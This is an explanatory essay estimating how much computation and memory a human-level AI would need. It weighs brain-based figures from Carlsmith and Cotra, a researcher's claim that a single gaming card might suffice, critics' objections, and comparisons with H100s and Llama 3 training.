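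These limits on parallel training don't affect a small machine. Epoch AI notes that they don't prevent training for longer, as long as the model and the optimizer's data fit in memory. Models of modest size are also far from the latency limit on any cluster. For Llama 3-70B, with 80 layers, 15 trillion training tokens and batches of 4 million tokens, latency sets a minimum training time of about three hours.

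A small machine is limited instead by its memory, the time it takes to read the weights, and the total arithmetic it can do. Energy matters mainly because it limits how much arithmetic the machine can do at a given power. The electricity is fairly cheap. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's 2023 price.

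## Estimates from the brain of the smallest sufficient machine

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 draws 700. The brain's computation and memory are enough for human-level performance, so some possible machine with the same resources could perform as well, given the right software. Those resources are therefore an upper bound on what the smallest sufficient machine needs.

Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) compares these estimates to counting the bricks in a bridge. Someone who knows of only one bridge across a river can count its bricks and conclude that 100,000 are enough, but the count doesn't show how many fewer would also be enough. If the bridge is made of steel, they first have to work out how many bricks could replace that much steel. Estimates from the brain also need a conversion like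 this, because neurons don't perform FLOP.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of conversion. The one he trusts most counts signals between cells. Neurons send electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons across connections called synapses. Each arriving spike makes the next neuron a little more or less likely to fire. A simple model needs about one FLOP to calculate that effect, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated:

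10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1–1 spikes per second × 1–100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Calculating whether each neuron fires would take the same range of computation, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, if each of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons needs 100 to 1 million FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks this range probably also covers learning and the brain's slower signaling.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
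|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes arriving at synapses | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Functional | An old estimate for detecting edges and motion in the retina | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Functional | Image classifiers compared with the visual cortex (high-end case) | 3 × 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | The brain's power and Landauer's minimum energy | at most 7 × 10²¹ |
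| Communication | Signal traffic in brains and supercomputers | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

The functional method estimates the computation a computer needs to roughly do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. For example, an efficient image classifier uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognize around ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. In the high-end case, Carlsmith assumes that the classifier would need 1,000 times more computation to see as well as a person, or 10¹³ FLOP per second, and that the task occupies only 0.003–0.03% of the brain. Dividing 10¹³ by those shares gives the range in the table. He admits that both assumptions are little more than guesses.

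The limit method divides the brain's 20 watts by the energy needed to erase one bit, which gives a maximum of about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. This isn't a strict ceiling on the FLOP a computer would need, because the brain may compute in ways that erase few bits, but several of Carlsmith's experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

Overall, he judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. One H100 has a peak 16-bit speed of almost exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A chip that matched this speed on 20 watts, the power the brain uses, would be about 35 times as efficient as the H100. That efficiency is still within the estimated limit for conventional chips.

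Carlsmith assumes that the machine has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, so his estimates don't mean that one H100 could replace a brain. He says they can't be used to determine which actual computers would suffice. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low requirements.

### Whether a gaming card could be enough

In 2023 an AI safety researcher filled in the missing memory figure. He gave a 75% chance that one PC with an RTX 4090, the gaming card that preceded the RTX 5090, could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate applies a few years after people learn how to build such an AI, once they have had time to make it efficient.

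For computation, he used the lower end of Carlsmith's synapse count and about one FLOP per spike, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He considers even this generous. A laptop can multiply two numbers much faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Programmers who understood the brain's methods could likewise skip simulating neurons, and he guesses, without giving a justification, that this would save a factor of about 100. The card runs at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, so it roughly meets the requirement even without this saving.

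His memory estimate starts from language models:

1. GPT-3 would take about 100 GB after compression.
2. It knows perhaps 100 times as much as any one person about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on, so a person's share of such knowledge would take about 1 GB, or 10 billion bits.
3. That knowledge occupies about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex holds at most about 100 billion bits.

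A hundred billion bits is 12.5 GB, which he rounds to 10. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount. The card can read 1,000 GB per second, so it could go through everything the person knows about 100 times a second.

But a neural network needs more than 12.5 GB to store 12.5 GB of information. Storage experiments measured 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so 100 billion bits would need 28 to 50 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, those parameters take 28 to 50 GB, more than the card's 24 GB. At 4 bits each, they would fit or nearly fit, but in the one test of this, rounding to 4 bits destroyed most of the stored knowledge. So even on his original figure, a single card falls somewhat short unless someone finds a denser way to store knowledge.

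In 2024 he published two corrections. The first concerns Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Their text might compress to 3 GB, and Peek also memorized phone books, which compress poorly. The researcher therefore raised his limit tenfold, to about 100 GB or a trillion bits. By the same conversion, that is 280 to 500 billion parameters, far too many for any gaming card.

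He kept his 75% anyway, saying his estimate allowed for such errors. A PC might still be enough, because people don't consult everything they know at every moment. Someone may need a reminder before a painting brings to mind a drawing from years ago. A program that worked this way could keep most of its knowledge in the PC's ordinary memory, as large mixture-of-experts models can. That would support the claim about the PC, but not the simpler idea that everything fits on the card.

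The second correction is that acquiring useful knowledge may take much more memory than storing it. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, most of them wrong, in case the evidence eventually favors one. The researcher suggests that this is why training a large network and compressing it tends to beat training a small one. The pruning experiments only partly support this explanation, since small networks nearly caught up when they trained on as much text.

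### Objections about synapses and chips

One critic accepted the count of 10¹⁴ synaptic spikes per second but argued that a graphics card couldn't process them efficiently. These cards reach their top speed only when they multiply dense tables of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so a dense table of them would be mostly zeros. Updating its 10¹⁵ entries 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ operations per second, over a thousand times what the researcher assumed. Skipping the zeros would require reading about one byte per spike, or 10¹⁴ bytes per second, which is the combined bandwidth of 100 such cards.

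Another critic estimated the brain's memory directly. If 68 billion neurons have 1,000 connections each, and every connection takes one byte, the total is 68 terabytes. Storing that would take about 850 H100s, or 245 GB300s.

The researcher replied that a machine doesn't need one stored number per synapse. A synapse both stores information and computes with it, so a fact that takes part in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. Groups of about ten neighboring synapses may also act as a single connection. And the visual cortex seems to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, whereas an artificial network can use one set of parameters everywhere. The second critic answered that each parallel unit would need its own copy of the parameters, but a graphics chip can read a parameter from the card's main memory once and apply it to many parts of an image.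 The critic also conceded that a well-designed system probably wouldn't need the full 68 terabytes.

These replies explain how 100 trillion synapses could hold only 100 billion bits, but don't establish that they do. There is also a tension in using the synapse count to estimate computation but not memory. The first critic argued that computation and memory are linked. A compact representation usually takes more computation to use, so shrinking the memory by a factor of 1,000 might raise the computation well above 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

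The researcher tested this against GPT-3. He assumed that a tenth of the brain handles language and abstract ideas, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the whole brain, a thought takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He put a forward and backward pass through GPT-3, the compact network, at 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter, the two passes take about 10¹² FLOP, which is a third as much. The comparison also treats one GPT-3 token as equivalent to a human thought, which is hard to defend. It is therefore only weak evidence against a huge penalty for compactness.

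Learning might take more computation than either side allowed. A third critic argued that synapses change in complicated ways during learning, and estimated 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that gives 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's main range. The critic would accept a much lower figure for a brain that only used what it had already learned.

### Much lower and much higher claims

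Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has claimed that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could eventually do it on a home computer from 1995, though getting close might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

The gaming-card researcher could find no written justification for these figures, and he doubts the first. A 286 can address only 16 MB of memory, about 1/800 of his original estimate of what a person knows. It would also be too slow to do even a few operations on every pixel of live video. A superintelligent programmer can't get around such limits, although a blind AI that looked most things up would need less memory and computing power.

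Chess provides a better argument for low requirements. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed out in 2018 that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any person. A chess network of this strength probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has around a billion synapses. Evolution didn't design brains for chess or science, so a machine built for science might also need much less than a human brain. But chess has fixed rules and a small board, and nobody knows how far the comparison extends to open-ended research.

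The forecasting site Metaculus asked how much computation a human-level AI would use five years after its first demonstration. In January 2023 the median estimate from 108 forecasters was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

| Estimate | FLOP per second | H100s at peak 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming-card estimate | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Carlsmith, main range | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | 0.01–100 |
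| Objection about sparse connections | 10¹⁷ | 100 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 300 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 1 million |

The only detailed argument the researcher found behind the Metaculus number was that evolution should have brought the brain close to Landauer's limit. He objected that a nerve fiber spends energy carrying a signal without computing anything. A better defense of the forecast is that forecasters had to predict what developers would actually build, and developers might reach the goal by scaling up an inefficient method. The brain estimates concern what is possible with the right method.

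### The computation in a lifetime of learning

All these figures are for running a finished mind, and learning takes longer. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does

10⁹ × (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) = 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP

between birth and the age of 32. Between 30 and 320 H100s could do this much in 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. Meta used at least six times as much to train Llama 3-70B, and Grok 4 took at least 500 times as much. Yet even newer models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. If the brain estimates are roughly right, current training methods get much less out of each FLOP than a child does.

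The brain also needs unusually little training relative to use. Raising an engineer to age 20 takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work, while training Llama 3-70B took about 360,000 times the computation of running it for a year at 4 tokens per second.

One proposed explanation is that the brain is very large for the amount it experiences. At 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 10¹⁴ parameters should train on 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or about 16 million years of reading. People don't live that long, so large brains may have evolved to make up for short lives. The gaming-card researcher doubts that this is most of the explanation, partly because he thinks the brain stores far less than its synapse count suggests. But by the same rule, even a 50-billion-parameter network should train on about 8,000 years of reading. People also learn from sight, sound and action,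 so word counts understate their training data. They still seem to learn much more from each example than language models do.

The efficiency of the learning method determines how much more hardware it takes to train a human-level AI than to run one. If developers found a method as efficient as the brain's, training would need only modest hardware, though a machine that only matched the brain's speed would take three decades. If they don't, a gaming PC might run a human-level AI that only a large cluster could have trained.

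### Whether evolution's work has to be added

A newborn's brain already has structure, because evolution shaped how it learns over hundreds of millions of years. The lifetime figure may therefore leave out most of the training. Epoch AI notes that there is no single obvious way to define the computation that "trained" the human brain.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, worked through several definitions to estimate the compute needed to train an AI that would transform the economy. The lifetime figure is the smallest, at 10²⁴ FLOP. For the largest, she estimated the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Tiny worms called nematodes stand in for the typical ancestor. About 10²¹ of them, each doing some 10⁴ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, come to 10⁴¹ FLOP. (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10⁴⁵, which doesn't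 match her calculation.)

| What sets the training compute | Cotra's median for 2020 methods, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10²⁷ |
| A large neural network with feedback within minutes | 10³¹ |
| The same, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| The same, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ |
| A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ |

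Cotra raised the lifetime figure a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, before using it. One reason is that babies may be born with a rough sense of faces, language, physics and the edges of objects, which an AI would have to learn or get from its designers. Another is that existing models needed far more data than people do. GPT-3, for instance, trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading.

The case for counting evolution is strongest if the main difficulty is producing the ability to learn quickly. Testing whether a system learns well requires having it learn something, which may take months or years per attempt. Evolution made an enormous number of such attempts. Cotra therefore gave little weight to the lifetime figure and more to the neural network estimates in the middle of the table.

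However, developers don't have to repeat evolution's search. Natural selection used far larger populations than it needed, and whether an animal survived was a noisy measure of how well its brain worked. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, less than animals' nervous systems together performed in one second of evolution. If AI needed as much computation as evolution used to reach the same abilities, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

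The information we inherit from evolution is also compact. The human genome contains about 750 MB, or 6 billion bits, and much of that concerns the rest of the body. The whole genome is only 6% of the size of the researcher's original estimate of what an adult has learned, so a finished machine would need little extra memory for its inborn abilities. But those bits could still be hard to find, just as a short password can take a very long search. An estimate of the work needed to *discover* a good learning method therefore has to include evolution's work, but an estimate of the work needed to use a known method does not.

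### From a possible machine to a known method

In 2020 Cotra had another reason to doubt the lifetime figure. If 10²⁴ FLOP were enough with the methods of the time, some company could have afforded the training run and would probably have tried it. The largest runs have since used far more compute than that, which strengthens her point about those methods but is not evidence about methods that nobody has found.

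Better algorithms could still narrow the gap. Looking back at Cotra's work, Astral Codex Ten (2026) argues that her biggest mistake was to underestimate how fast algorithms improve. They cut the compute needed about threefold a year, rather than by the 30% or so she assumed. Six years at that rate would reduce her 10²⁷ FLOP to about 1.4 × 10²⁴, close to the lifetime figure. But other entries in her table would remain far out of reach, and the calculation applies a rate measured on language models to a kind of system that doesn't exist yet.

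The computation needed to run the system already looks like a smaller obstacle. At 4 tokens per second, roughly a person's reading speed, Llama 3-70B uses 5.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, about 1,800 times less than Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ for the brain. A model would need 125 trillion active parameters to use that much at the same speed. Models that fit on gaming cards already match the exam scores of slightly older frontier models, so the minimum computation for some skills must be far below the brain's total. For skills that no model has yet mastered, it is unclear whether current models are too small or need a different method.

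The first human-level system could well use much more computation than the brain. Cotra cites a brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the artificial versions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. The gaming-card researcher thinks that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that developers missed an important principle the brain uses and made up for it with scale. His 75% estimate applies to a mature method, years after its discovery, so he could be right even if the first version filled a data center.
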